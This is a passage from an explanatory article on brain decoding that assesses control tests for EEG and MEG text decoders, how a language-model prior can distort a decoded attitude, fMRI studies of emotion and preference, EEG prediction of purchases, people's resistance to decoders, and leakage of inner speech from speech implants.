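Processing the windows together seemed to more than double accuracy, from 9.5 to 22.3 per cent, but accuracy was almost as high with the artificial signal. The 9.5 per cent is the better estimate of what the decoder reads from the brain, and it is still well above chance. The result held for 32 other listeners and in two other datasets. Results in the original study also hinted at this. Processing the windows together helped in seven of its nine datasets, and the other two were the only ones that showed every word for the same length of time.

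Many researchers would have run the test in the fifth row, which uses fresh noise in each window. The result, 5.8 per cent against 22.3, would have made the decoder look sound. A no-signal control has to keep everything about the input, including its timing, except the brain activity. The same problem can arise with EEG whenever researchers cut overlapping windows at known word times.

Brain2Qwerty also processes its windows together, but its accuracy fell almost to chance with the artificial signal, so it passed the same control. Yang and Duan (2026) report in *Technical Report on RUNE* that their system ranked the right word in its top ten of 50 candidates 64 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Their system processes up to 50 overlapping windows together, so the artificial-signal test would be needed to show how much of that score comes from the brain.

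### Repairing the decoder

Jayalath and Parker Jones remedied this by decoding each word separately, so the network never sees the overlap. This also made it more useful to average the decoder's output over several recordings of the same word and to add a language model.

The researchers tested the repaired system on 200 sentences that a hospital patient might need, built from 92 words. Nobody had heard these sentences during the recordings, so the researchers assembled each one from separate MEG responses to its individual words. The program was given the number of words in each sentence. On the 100 simplest sentences, the word error rate was 65.6 per cent with one recording of each word and 36.6 per cent with five. On the more varied sentences, the rates were 76.3 and 44.8 per cent.

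The language model alone got 73.8 per cent of words wrong on the simple sentences. With one recording per word, adding the brain data reduced errors by only about eight percentage points. With five recordings, the decoder alone got 74.3 per cent wrong, about the same as the language model alone, and combining the two halved the error. Replacing the MEG signal with noise raised the error to 97.1 per cent, and matching the decoder's output to the wrong words raised it to 88.3 per cent.

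These figures also show why a noise test is not enough. Noise does worse than no signal at all because it pushes the language model away from likely sentences. The original decoder, combined with the same language model, got 77 to 79 per cent of words wrong, which is better than noise but worse than the language model without any recording.

### How a decoder can invent an attitude

The repaired system chooses the sentence with the highest score under this rule:

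score(sentence) = Σ brain evidence for each word + λ × log P(sentence | prompt)

The brain evidence is higher when the MEG response to a word better matches the candidate's meaning. P is the language model's prior, and the prompt is a short description of the situation. The weight λ sets how much the language model counts. The researchers tuned λ on separate sentences and arrived at 1.5 with one recording per word, 1 with two, and 0.5 with three or more. The best-performing system relied more on the language model when the brain evidence was weaker.

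Suppose a decoder has to choose between "I like this candidate" and "I dislike this candidate". The language model gives the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. The person dislikes the candidate, and the brain evidence favours "dislike" by 1.5 to 1. With λ = 1, the calculation is:

- like: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- dislike: 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3
- probability of "like": 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 0.73

In the logarithms of the scoring rule, "like" gets −0.22 and "dislike" gets 0.41 − 1.61 = −1.20. The decoder outputs "I like this candidate", the opposite of what the brain evidence favoured. To reverse the answer, the brain evidence would have to favour "dislike" by more than 4 to 1. The same evidence gives different answers as the weight changes:

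| Weight on the language model (λ) | Probability of "like" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 |

More recordings help if their errors are independent. Four recordings that each favour "dislike" by 1.5 to 1 together favour it by about 5 to 1, enough to outweigh the language model at λ = 1.

If 80 per cent of voters liked the candidate, 0.73 would be a sensible statistical estimate for someone whose brain data leaned slightly the other way. It would be a poor basis for a claim about that person, though, because most of it comes from the prior, which is information about other voters. A language model's probabilities also reflect how often people write such sentences, which may differ from how many people hold the view. They depend on the prompt as well. When Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced their description of a patient talking to hospital staff with a generic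 one, the word error rate rose from 36.6 to 55.2 per cent on the same brain data. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore change what the decoder reports.

The decoder prints a confident sentence without the 0.73, so the reader sees none of this. Standard scores would also barely penalize the mistake. Printing "like" instead of "dislike" gets one word in four wrong, a word error rate of 25 per cent, which is lower than the repaired system's average.

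The errors also fall on people with the less common preference. If 80 of 100 voters like a candidate, 20 dislike the candidate, and the brain evidence never favours either answer by more than 3 to 1, the decoder reports "like" for all 100. It is 80 per cent accurate but wrong about everyone who dislikes the candidate, and it would give the same answers with the headset switched off.

### What to ask about BrainLLM

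Sabi, a Silicon Valley startup, is developing a beanie with EEG sensors that is meant to turn inner speech into text, as Jungco (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley Startup Debuts Brain-Reading Wearable Beanie*. In December 2026 the company launched a preview of a system called BrainLLM without publishing accuracy figures.

Academic results give little reason to expect accurate transcription. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* describes decoding unrestricted text from speech-related brain activity as still out of reach for non-invasive systems, including MEG. However, Jain's decoder kept improving with more data, and a company with many customers could collect far more EEG than a university laboratory. The missing figures do not show that BrainLLM fails. The survey by Yang and colleagues treats a missing control as an unknown, not as evidence for or against a system.

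*Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025), a review, recommends that EEG-to-text studies compare their results with noise, report scores with and without teacher forcing, and test models trained on EEG with noise as input. The later work adds to that list. Someone reading an accuracy claim for BrainLLM, or for any similar product, should look for:

- The score of the language model alone, with the same prompt and the same list of possible words. The system has to beat this before the headset has contributed anything.
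- Scores with artificial signals that keep the original timing, and with real recordings matched to the wrong sentences.
- What the program knew during the test, such as the preceding words, when each word began, how many words there were, or a fixed list of possible sentences.
- Results on new sentences, on a different day from the calibration, and on people whose recordings the company did not use for training.
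- How the company knew what the wearer was silently saying. If wearers read each sentence from a screen first, the decoder may be picking up the reading. If they moved their lips or jaw slightly, it may be picking up muscle activity.
- What the system writes when nobody is wearing the beanie. A blank or a jumble is much safer than a fluent sentence.
- For any claim about opinions or preferences, a separate error rate for people whose answer is the less common one.

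## Experiments that decode emotion and preference

Text decoders recover words, so they reveal feelings only when those words express them. Other researchers train decoders to output an emotion or preference directly, such as how sad a film is or how many dollars a snack is worth. Some of these decoders learn from strangers' ratings, and a few from the ratings of the person in the scanner.

### From a few emotions to thirty-four

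For years, researchers trained programs on activity from the whole brain to tell a few states apart, such as fear from anger. This produces a map of weights, often called a signature, that turns a new scan into a score. *Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies* trained a signature on 59 people to separate negative emotional experience from a control condition. It also worked on 33 new people without any adjustment, so this kind of reading needs no calibration for each new person. But the signature only has to separate two conditions, and other differences between them, such as how closely people pay attention, can help it do so.

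In *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed* (2020), Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues used fMRI to record five volunteers' brain activity as they watched 2,181 short silent clips. Other people had rated the clips for 34 emotions in an earlier study. The researchers fitted linear models to predict those ratings from the volunteers' brain activity, and succeeded for every emotion except envy, contempt and guilt. With so many clips, a correlation of about 0.1 was enough to count as success.

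The 34 predictions were more informative together. Given one volunteer's predictions and the ratings of two clips, a program correctly identified which clip the volunteer had watched in 81.9 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the researchers replaced the 34 emotions with 14 broad dimensions, including valence, accuracy fell to 68.7 per cent. Brain activity therefore distinguished between kinds of emotion as well as between pleasant and unpleasant ones.

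A decoder that only recognised what was on the screen could also score well. To check for this, Horikawa and colleagues tested whether the emotion ratings predicted brain activity better than descriptions of the objects in the clips and of their meaning. The ratings did in brain regions far from the sensory areas. Some of these regions are also active when people think about other minds, so the volunteers may have been judging how other people would feel. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that the raters' feelings may not match the volunteers'. They still suggest using the method to evaluate products for marketing.

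Emotions that people perceive in a film seem easier to predict than emotions they feel. In *Cerebral topographies of perceived and felt emotions*, researchers averaged brain activity over viewers and used it to predict ratings of films left out of the training. Among emotions with reliable ratings, they predicted 69.6 per cent of perceived emotions and 54.4 per cent of felt emotions better than chance. Among emotions with less reliable ratings, the figures were 29.4 and 23.5 per cent.

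Some researchers now use no human raters. *Decoding Naturalistic Emotion Dynamics from the Brain* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI recordings of 26 people listening to the first chapter of *Alice in Wonderland*. GPT-4 scored each passage of the text for eight emotions, and decoders learned to predict the scores from how strongly activity in 400 brain regions rose and fell together. On the last tenth of the 13-minute chapter, the best decoder explained 59 per cent of the variation in the scores. The scores were the same for all 26 listeners, whatever each of them felt, so this figure doesn't measure how well the decoder predicted each person's own emotions.

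### EmoMind, step by step

Horikawa's mind-captioning decoder described what people saw but left out how they felt about it. Mohammed, Gu and Fang (2026), in *EmoMind*, tried to add the feeling. They reused the recordings from that study, in which six people watched 2,108 clips, and set aside 72 clips for testing. Their system, also called EmoMind, works as follows:

1. A linear model fitted to one person turns brain activity into the numbers that a language model gives to text. The program looks through the captions of the training clips and retrieves the one with the closest numbers. This gives a neutral description, written for a different clip.
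2. Another linear model, also fitted to that person, turns the same brain activity into 34 numbers, one for each emotion in the list from the 2020 experiment.
3. A language model called BART rewrites the neutral caption to match the 34 numbers. It has learned a vector for each emotion, multiplies each vector by its number, and reads the results alongside the caption.

BART learned this from captions that GPT-4o had rewritten to stress one emotion at a given strength. In 40 per cent of training examples, the emotion numbers were all zero and BART had to copy the caption unchanged. It therefore has both a neutral and an emotional way of representing a scene, and the researchers exaggerate the difference between them:

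H = H_neutral + (1 + w) × (H_emotional − H_neutral)

BART writes the caption from the representation H. The researchers set w to 2, which moves the text three times as far from neutral as the decoded numbers alone would. How strongly a caption expresses an emotion therefore depends partly on this setting, so an intense caption does not necessarily reflect an intense feeling.

To score the captions, the researchers trained a separate program to estimate the 34 emotions from text. The correlation averaged 0.265 across the emotions, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation. The paper defines this correlation in two ways. In the main text, it is between the caption and the emotions decoded from the brain, which would measure how closely BART follows its instructions. In the appendix, it is between the caption and the clip's true ratings, which would measure accuracy.

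The appendix also describes a no-signal control. The researchers replaced the 34 decoded numbers with random ones that had the same averages and the same correlations with one another.

| Measure | Brain data | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the clip's emotions | 0.265 | 0.069 |
| Agreement between how the clips differ in the 34 numbers and in the captions | 0.635 | 0.140 |
| Difference between the six people's captions for the same clip | 0.615 | 0.878 |
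| Correlation between how alike two people's numbers are and how alike their captions are | 0.330 | 0.195 |

Unlike the early EEG-to-text systems, EmoMind gets most of its score from brain signals. The control also weakens an argument that Mohammed and colleagues make from the variety of EmoMind's captions. These varied much more across the six people than the captions GPT-4 wrote from a short list of each person's decoded emotions, but captions generated from random numbers varied even more. Variety alone is therefore not evidence that the system has picked up individual feelings.

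In another test, the researchers gave BART the emotion numbers from a different clip. If BART inferred the emotion from the scene, its caption would still express the original clip's main emotion. This happened 2.8 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. When GPT-4 received a list of the other clip's top five emotions, it happened 8.3 per cent of the time. The emotion in EmoMind's captions therefore comes from the numbers. The numbers can still be wrong, in which case BART expresses the wrong emotion. For a test clip of someone pushing a pin through a tongue for a piercing, the raters mostly reported disgust and empathic pain, but EmoMind's caption invited curiosity about what the person would do next with their lips and tongue.

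### Whose feelings EmoMind learned

Strangers rated the clips, and the researchers used the same ratings to train the decoders for all six people. If two people's captions for a new clip differ, the two may have felt differently, but one of them may instead have moved in the scanner or stopped paying attention, or their brains may differ in anatomy. Nobody compared the captions with what the six people said they felt, so we cannot tell from EmoMind's results which explanation is right.

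Mohammed and colleagues also trained emotion decoders on five of the people and tested them on the sixth. The average correlation with the ratings was 0.230, about two-thirds of the 0.347 for decoders trained on the person's own recordings, though the proportion ranged from 47 to 79 per cent. Someone could therefore get a rough reading from a person who had never provided calibration data, if that person lay in a scanner and watched the clips. The reading would be of little use for spying, because each clip has fixed ratings that anyone who knows which clip is playing can look up.

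### Decoding a person's own ratings

In *Neural Decoding as Cognitive Inference* (Guo, Jing and colleagues, 2026), thirty people watched the same films in an fMRI scanner and rated them for fear, engagement, happiness, sadness and disgust. A decoder could predict these ratings fairly well just by recognising the film, so the researchers subtracted each film's average rating among the training participants from both the viewer's rating and the decoder's prediction.

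For example, suppose a film's average happiness rating is 6, a viewer gives it 8, and the decoder predicts that she will give it 7. Subtracting the average leaves +2 for the viewer and +1 for the decoder, which correctly predicted that she would rate the film above average. The researchers correlated the two sets of differences across films. Their decoder did better than NeuroSTORM, an existing model for analysing fMRI, on all five ratings.

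This is much better evidence than EmoMind's that fMRI carries some information about an individual's reaction. But subtracting the same average from two numbers can make them agree a little even if the decoder has no predictive ability, because any error in the average affects both. NeuroSTORM's predictions went through the same subtraction, so the gap between the two decoders is more convincing than either decoder's score.

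The signal about individual differences also looks modest. Among 17 people who had rated every film, pairs with more similar brain representations also tended to give more similar ratings. The correlation was 0.314, so similarity in the brain accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how similar the ratings were. NeuroSTORM reached 0.145. In a separate dataset of 26 people, the decoder also tracked how pleasant they found the future events they imagined. It could not have relied on recognising a film there, but any cue about what to imagine could have revealed part of the answer.

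Some researchers argue that brain activity might be a better guide to emotion than what people report. In *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, Du, Lu and colleagues (2025) had an AI model that takes video as input pick the odd one out of three clips, about seven million times, and used its choices to map how the clips relate emotionally. This map matched the brain activity of five viewers better than a map built from human ratings. But the ratings came from other people, so the result cannot show that the five viewers misreported their own feelings. The AI map was also a better match in parts of the visual cortex, so some of its advantage may reflect what the clips looked like.

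### Mood and implants

A reaction to a clip passes in seconds, whereas a mood can last for days. Decoding mood would therefore require many recordings of the same person on good days and bad, each with a report of how the person felt. Implanted electrodes suit this better than scanners because they stay in place. Guo and colleagues trained a decoder on one session of recordings from implanted electrodes, and it still worked up to 208 days later, although the raw signal had drifted. The task was to recognise spoken commands, so the result shows that one calibration can last for months but not that mood can be decoded.

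A mood decoder, unlike a command decoder, can appear accurate when it has only learned the passage of time. This can happen if a patient's depression lifts steadily after surgery while the electrodes' signal slowly changes. Testing the decoder on a later relapse would help distinguish the two, because a decoder that tracked time would predict continued improvement.

### How the brain tracks what things are worth

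Researchers who study preferences can use volunteers' real bids as the right answers. Much of this work concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the bottom of the frontal lobes near the midline, and the ventral striatum, a deep structure involved in reward. Activity in both tends to rise with how much a person values what is in front of them.

In *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, Khaw, Grab and colleagues (2015) tested how widely this holds. They scanned thirty people who were looking at snacks, consumer goods, everyday activities and proposals to protect the environment. Afterwards the participants bid for the snacks, chose between the goods, and rated how pleasant the activities were. For each proposal, they said whether they would accept various increases in taxpayers' utility bills to pay for it. Activity in one or both regions tracked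 the value of the snacks, goods and activities, although the researchers used a lenient statistical threshold when they tested each category separately.

No such signal appeared for the value people placed on the environmental proposals. On average, people offered more money for the proposals than for the snacks, yet the proposals produced less activity in these regions. People's answers still revealed their opinions, since the answers were consistent when the researchers repeated the questions, and a subset of 15 people gave similar answers when they bid for the proposals instead.

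When people want something for themselves, brain signals follow their individual taste. Seak, Volkmann and colleagues (2021), in *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options*, offered 24 people combinations of a fatty milkshake and a sugary one. Before the scan, each person made 504 choices, which the researchers used to work out which combinations that person liked equally. One person might be as happy with a little of the fatty shake as with a lot of the sugary one. In the scanner, activity in the striatum, the midbrain and part of the orbitofrontal cortex was similar for combinations that a person liked equally and changed when the person preferred one to another, so it reflected preference and not just the amount of fat or sugar. The researchers could show this only because they already knew each person's preferences from the 504 choices.

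Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, scanned 14 people for three days each, with over 900 trials per person, while they considered single items and pairs of items. A decoder predicted better than chance how much people were willing to pay, and in several prefrontal regions a decoder trained on single items also worked on pairs. But the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rescaled its response depending on whether the offer was a single item or a pair, even though the two came up in random order, so its signal does not translate directly into a price.

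On average, people bid $3.34 for a single food item, with a standard deviation of $3.30, and $5.96 for a pair, with a standard deviation of $4.44. A snack worth $6.64 and a pair worth $10.40 are therefore each one standard deviation above the average for their type. If the brain scales each type separately, they produce the same signal. In that case, a strong response means that a person values something highly for its type, and an advertiser would still have to ask how much they would pay.

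### Predicting purchases from EEG

These fMRI studies establish a relationship over hundreds of trials, whereas EEG studies for marketing often try to predict single choices. Afshar and Azimi (2025), in *EEG-Based Consumer Behavior Prediction*, list earlier studies with accuracies from 72 to 97 per cent. The two highest figures, both about 97 per cent, come from studies of 25 people looking at 42 product images.

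The study used a public dataset in which 42 people wearing EEG caps looked through a supermarket brochure and picked out what they intended to buy, while an eye tracker recorded which product each person was looking at. The results suggest caution because purchases made up only about a fifth of the recordings analysed, so a program that always predicted "no purchase" would be right about 79 per cent of the time.

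| Program | Accuracy | Purchases it found | "Buy" predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | About 79% | 0% | None made |
| Random forest | 78.6% | 1% | 20% |
| Support vector machine | 78.0% | 18% | 44% |
| Logistic regression on 100 selected features | 64.4% | 51% | 29% |
| Graph neural network that found the most purchases | 61.9% | 54% | 29% |

The random forest is the most accurate of the four trained models, but it is useless because it misses 99 per cent of purchases. The graph neural network finds just over half of the purchases, and 29 per cent of its "buy" predictions are right, compared with about 21 per cent for random guessing. EEG seems to contain a little information about purchases.

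Even this might overstate how well the programs read a decision. Afshar and Azimi used an ordinary five-fold test, in which one person's recordings can appear in both the training and test data. Some people buy more than others, and EEG differs between people, so a program could learn to recognise the heavy buyers and predict "buy" for them more often. Only a test on new people would rule this out. Judging an accuracy of 97 per cent requires the same test, as well as the proportion of purchases.

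### Attitudes

One study in Afshar and Azimi's list reported 87 per cent accuracy in predicting the attitudes of 20 people towards advertisements. Guo and colleagues analysed ratings of how likeable people found short videos, and again did better than NeuroSTORM. Both studies measured passing reactions to something on a screen, not lasting political or social attitudes.

A decoder could seem to detect such an attitude when it is detecting something else. Suppose researchers scan supporters of two parties while they watch a speech, and train a program to tell the groups apart. If one party's supporters are older on average, the program can succeed by detecting age, which affects brain anatomy and blood flow. It would then misclassify a young person who supports that party. Even if the researchers matched the groups for age, the program might be detecting that supporters are more familiar with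 their own candidate's voice. Of the experiments above, the one by Khaw and colleagues comes closest to testing opinions about policy, and in it the usual value signals did not reflect what people said.

### Brain decoding compared with asking

Marketers often justify brain measurements by saying that surveys are biased. Afshar and Azimi mention the halo effect, in which a good impression of one feature of a product influences opinions of the rest. But their programs learned from what people said they intended to buy, so they have the same biases. A better test would be whether the programs predict what people still buy a month later.

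Asking people is also much easier. A volunteer can rate a film in a few seconds, whereas Guo and colleagues needed an fMRI scanner to recover part of that rating. Brain data would add the most when a person cannot answer, does not want to, or would have to stop what they were doing to answer. An imperfect reading might be worth having for someone who is completely paralysed, but it invades the privacy of someone who has refused to answer.

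Brain data also have to improve on what a company already knows, such as which products its customers looked at longest. The brochure experiment recorded gaze with an eye tracker at the same time as the EEG. The most useful test would first predict purchases from gaze and past choices, then add the brain data and measure the improvement. An EEG signal that only reflected how long someone had looked at a product would add nothing, even if it predicted purchases well on its own. Forecasting a whole market is different because errors about individuals can cancel out.

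### Why 70 per cent accuracy can mislead

Suppose a decoder looks for a state that 10 per cent of people have, such as a strong dislike of their employer. It is right 70 per cent of the time, both for people who have the state and for people who do not. Out of 1,000 people:

- 100 have the state, and the decoder flags 70 of them.
- 900 do not, and the decoder wrongly flags 270 of them.

The decoder flags 340 people, of whom 70, or 21 per cent, have the state.

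If the decoder reads each person five times and takes the majority result, its accuracy rises from 70 to 84 per cent. It then flags about 84 of the 100 people who have the state and 147 of the 900 who do not, so 36 per cent of the people it flags have the state. With 21 readings, 80 per cent of the people it flags would have the state.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a mistake on one reading often makes a mistake on the next more likely. For example, someone's anatomy may differ from that of the people in the training data, or the cap may sit slightly wrong for the whole session. A decoder that relies on a prior will also repeat its mistake, because the prior pushes every reading of that person in the same direction.

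Suppose the decoder always misreads one person in five, whether or not they have the state, and misreads everyone else 12.5 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on a single reading is still 70 per cent. The table shows how many of the people it flags have the state.

| Readings per person | Independent errors | One person in five always misread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 5 | 36% | 29% |
| 21 | 80% | 31% |

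Taking more than 21 readings would barely improve on 31 per cent. Readings on different days would help if the cause were a badly placed cap, but not if it were anatomy. Someone who sees 21 readings that nearly all agree may still become very confident about the wrong person.

### Who could profit from weak readings

Decoding with weak accuracy can still be profitable when mistakes cost little. Suppose a company sends free samples at $1.50 each and earns $10 from every person who then buys. If 100 people in 1,000 would buy, sending samples to everyone costs $1,500 and earns $1,000, a loss of $500. If the company sends samples only to the 340 people flagged by a single reading, it spends $510 and earns $700 from the 70 who buy, a profit of $190 even though 270 samples are wasted.

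The $190 would also have to cover the headsets. An app whose users already wear headsets would have almost no extra cost. It could also make thousands of small guesses, such as which song to play next, and profit from being right slightly more often than before.

An employer that used the same reading to decide whom to promote would wrongly pass over 270 people for every 70 it identified correctly. The employer might never find out, because the people it passed over could not show how they would have done in the job. Nearly all the harm from these errors would fall on the employees, so the employer would have little reason to stop.

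## Experiments on whether a person can refuse to be decoded

A person can refuse to supply the recordings that train a decoder or, once it has been trained, can try to think in a way that disrupts its readings. The Texas group tested both methods on its 2023 fMRI decoder. In 2025, a team working with paralysed volunteers tested whether a speech implant picks up silent words that its user did not mean to share.

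### Resisting in the scanner

The Texas researchers first tested decoders trained on other people's recordings. *Semantic decoding of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, by Tang, LeBel and colleagues, reports that these did substantially worse than decoders trained on the person's own. UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023) goes further, describing the output as unintelligible for people the decoder had not been trained on.

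Volunteers whose decoders worked then tried to defeat them. They listened to parts of a story while counting in sevens, silently naming and picturing animals, or silently telling themselves a different story. The decoded text matched the story they were hearing clearly less well when they named animals or told themselves another story than when they simply listened, whichever part of the cortex the decoder used. Counting in sevens did not reliably reduce the match.

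The likely reason is that the decoder looks for text whose meaning would explain the brain activity. Thinking of animals or a story would evoke other meanings in the same regions, while arithmetic would evoke few. Another of the group's experiments fits this explanation. When volunteers heard two speakers at once and attended to a different one on each repeat, the decoder reconstructed the speech they were attending to.

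The volunteers were well placed to resist. Huth (2023) states in the study's *Reporting Summary* that the people scanned were members of the laboratory, aged 23 to 36, so they probably knew roughly how the decoder worked. A stranger told to "think of something else" might well choose to count. The volunteers also had to distract themselves only for short stretches, with nothing at stake. A person under questioning would have to name animals for the whole scan, without knowing which moments mattered to the examiner.

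The decoder, for its part, had never learned to expect resistance. Suppose Anna names animals while a story plays. Her brain activity is then roughly a sum of two responses:

R ≈ g(L(story)) + g(L(animals)) + noise

As in the encoding models described earlier, L turns text into numbers and g predicts the brain's response to them. A decoder that searches for one text treats the animal names as noise. A decoder trained on recordings of people resisting might learn to search for both the animal names and the story, and report the story. The Texas group published all its other data, but Huth explains that it shares these recordings only on request, in case someone uses them to find ways around resistance.

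Even when a person resists successfully, the decoder still prints fluent text, which may be about something the person never thought. The scores don't measure this harm. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images from brain activity, points out that a person cannot contest a reading of something imagined, because there is no outside record to check it against. It adds that a decoder might pick up content that the person would sincerely deny having imagined. An examiner who already believes the decoder could take either kind of denial as a lie.

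### What cross-participant transfer changes

The 2023 result on decoders trained on other people now suggests weaker protection than it first did, because Tang and Huth's transfer method later reached a little over half the usual score after a person had watched little more than an hour of silent films. *Seeing Without Seeing* treats the weaker protection as a future concern, because the transfer experiments it covers used consenting volunteers looking at pictures.

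Some researchers are trying to remove the need to train a decoder on each person. *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026) describes a system that decodes vision, rather than language, from fMRI. It can decode what a new person is seeing without further training of the model, even on a different scanner. It still needs examples of that person's brain responding to known images, which it uses the way a chatbot uses examples in a prompt.

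Progress has been narrower for inner speech. *MindAlign* (2026) splits an fMRI decoder into a stage that converts a person's brain activity into a representation of meaning and a stage that turns that representation into words. Using a word stage trained on someone else lowered one participant's BERTScore only from 0.75 to about 0.70. But the brain stage still had to be trained on the participant's own recordings, so only the word stage, which was never much of an obstacle, could be reused across people.

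Thinking of something else should also work against a transferred decoder, because it scores candidate text against brain activity in the same way. This is an inference, since the 2023 resistance test used decoders trained on each person's own recordings. A transferred decoder is less accurate, so it is probably easier to defeat. A person who knew what the films were for could also spoil the recordings by closing their eyes.

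That condition matters more as the methods reach people to whom resistance is hard to explain. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* uses silent films to map how the brain represents meaning, partly so that this can be done in children and in people who have trouble understanding language. Such mapping could help these people most, but they are also the least likely to know that they can resist or how to do it.

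### Reading inner speech from implants

A person with a speech implant can't leave the device behind as a volunteer can leave a scanner, and also wants it to work. Their ability to refuse therefore depends on whether the implant can respond only to what they mean to say.

In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity from four people with arrays of tiny electrodes in the motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls movement. Three had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles, and one had had a stroke. Three of the four could make sounds that strangers could not understand, and the other could move only his eyes.

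The participants tried to say each of seven short words aloud or mouth it, imagined saying or hearing it, listened to a recording of it, and read it silently. In three of the four people, the words could be told apart better than chance in all of these conditions from activity in one small area of the motor cortex. One woman's silently spoken words were identifiable 73 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent when she tried to say them and 14 per cent for guessing. For another participant, the figures were 92 per cent for words she heard and 80 per cent for words she tried to say.

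Each word produced a similar pattern of brain activity whether the person tried to say it or only thought it, but the pattern was weaker for inner speech. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could therefore decode inner speech better than chance.

The team then deliberately built a decoder for inner speech. Participants silently said sentences shown on a screen, at their own pace. A neural network converted the electrode signals into probabilities for speech sounds, and a language model turned those into words. The training data combined up to an hour of inner speech with older recordings of attempted speech.

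| Vocabulary | People | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 3 | 14%, 24% and 33% |
| 125,000 words | 2 | 26% to 54%, over three sessions |

The large-vocabulary sessions tested only 15 to 29 sentences each, so those figures are rough, but they are far better than any non-invasive device has achieved with silent speech. The participants preferred silent speech to attempting to speak because it took less effort and made them look less strained. The people who most need a device that decodes silent speech could also be harmed most if it decodes words they meant to keep private.

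### What leaked when nobody asked for silent speech

Kunz and colleagues next looked for inner speech that participants had not been told to produce. One woman saw three arrows, memorised them, and moved a joystick in the same three directions. People often remember such sequences by silently repeating "up, right, up". Before she moved, signals from the electrodes in her speech area distinguished each of the three directions better than chance.

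Her hand movements alone could not explain this. When she saw a single arrow, too little to need rehearsing, the same area gave no usable signal, although the movement was the same. It also gave none when she copied a drawing of three connected lines, which she could remember as a picture. When the researchers told her which strategy to use, the signal was stronger with silent words than with mental pictures, although she remembered every sequence correctly with both strategies. A second participant showed a weaker effect, and only after the movement had begun.

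In another task, two participants counted shapes of one colour in a crowded grid. The researchers restricted the language model to number words and gave it no tendency to print them in order. The decoded numbers still rose over the course of each count, but did not rise when the researchers ran the same analysis on silently spoken sentences. The decoder had picked up people counting in their heads, though the rise was too gradual to follow each number exactly.

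The last task came closest to private thought. Participants read prompts to think about things such as their favourite food or a favourite film quotation, or to clear their minds. The decoder produced significantly more words when the prompt called for verbal thought than when participants tried to think of nothing. Most of the output was gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues decided not to publish it because they couldn't tell whether it matched what people had thought and because they wanted to protect the participants' privacy.

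They conclude that nobody can yet decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought in this way. Much thinking may never take the form of sentences, and these electrodes sample only a few square millimetres of cortex. But the woman with the joystick did not choose to reveal the words she was silently rehearsing. If she had known that the implant picked up silent words, she could have thought in pictures instead, which suggests that refusing sometimes depends on knowing what the device reads.

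### Training the decoder to ignore inner speech

For people who use an implant by trying to speak, the useful difference is between trying and imagining. Kunz and colleagues mixed attempted and silent words at random in the same session, so that slow drift in the electrodes could not pass for a difference between the two. They then took the average activity for all attempted words, c_attempted, and for all silent words, c_inner, and calculated the direction from one to the other:

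v = (c_attempted − c_inner) / ‖c_attempted − c_inner‖

The researchers call v the motor-intent dimension. To find out what it carries, they removed it from each recording x:

x − (x · v) v

The classifier still identified the words about as well as before, but it more often confused trying to say a word with imagining it. The direction v therefore carries information about whether the person means to speak, but little about which word. It was also present in the man who could move only his eyes, although his attempts to speak produced no visible movement.

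The team used this difference to train a decoder to ignore inner speech. They trained it on attempted sentences labelled with their sounds and silent sentences labelled as silence. In tests on stored recordings, it decoded attempted speech as well as a normal decoder and largely ignored the silent sentences. They have not yet tested it on a person in real time.

### The silent password

A decoder that ignores inner speech can't help someone who wants to use inner speech to communicate. For these users, Kunz and colleagues made the decoder print nothing until it detected a silently spoken password. They chose "chittychittybangbang" because people rarely think it by accident. One woman tested the system by saying 40 sentences with the password and the same 40 without it. It correctly unlocked or stayed locked in 79 of 80 trials.

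A second group has since tried the password with a different decoder. According to *Ваши мысли больше не только ваши*, a Russian news article (Antipov, 2026), researchers at RuxyTrace connected the published recordings to Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, in December 2026. They trained a small network, or adapter, to convert signals from 128 electrodes into a list of numbers and insert it into the 18th of the model's 28 layers. They did not change Qwen or convert the brain signals into words first.

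Given 100 silently spoken sentences built from the 50-word vocabulary, the system reproduced 21 exactly and got one word wrong in another 23. With recordings matched to the wrong sentences, it reproduced none exactly, so the exact matches did not come from the language model alone. On average it got about half the words right, fewer than the original team's decoders did with the same vocabulary.

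RuxyTrace also asked Qwen to choose which of four descriptions matched each sentence. Qwen chose correctly 62% of the time when it first wrote the sentence out, and 25% of the time, the rate for guessing, when it did not. The model apparently could not tell what a sentence meant without first recovering the words.

The password blocked all 33 recordings that the system was not supposed to decode. It also rejected 12 of the 47 attempts that contained the correct password, so a user would have to repeat it about one time in four. With a less strict detector, users would repeat the password less often, but more private speech might get through.

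Thirty-three clean trials leave a good deal of room for leaks. A device that let through 1 private sentence in 100 would block all 33 about 72 per cent of the time:

0.99³³ ≈ 0.72

If a device leaked 1 per cent of silent sentences, a user who silently said 500 a day would see about five on the screen. A device that leaked 9 per cent would still pass the test roughly one time in twenty. The device also has to recognise the password among ordinary thoughts. In the original experiment, the researchers trained the language model to expect the password in half of all sentences, far more often than a user would say it in daily life.

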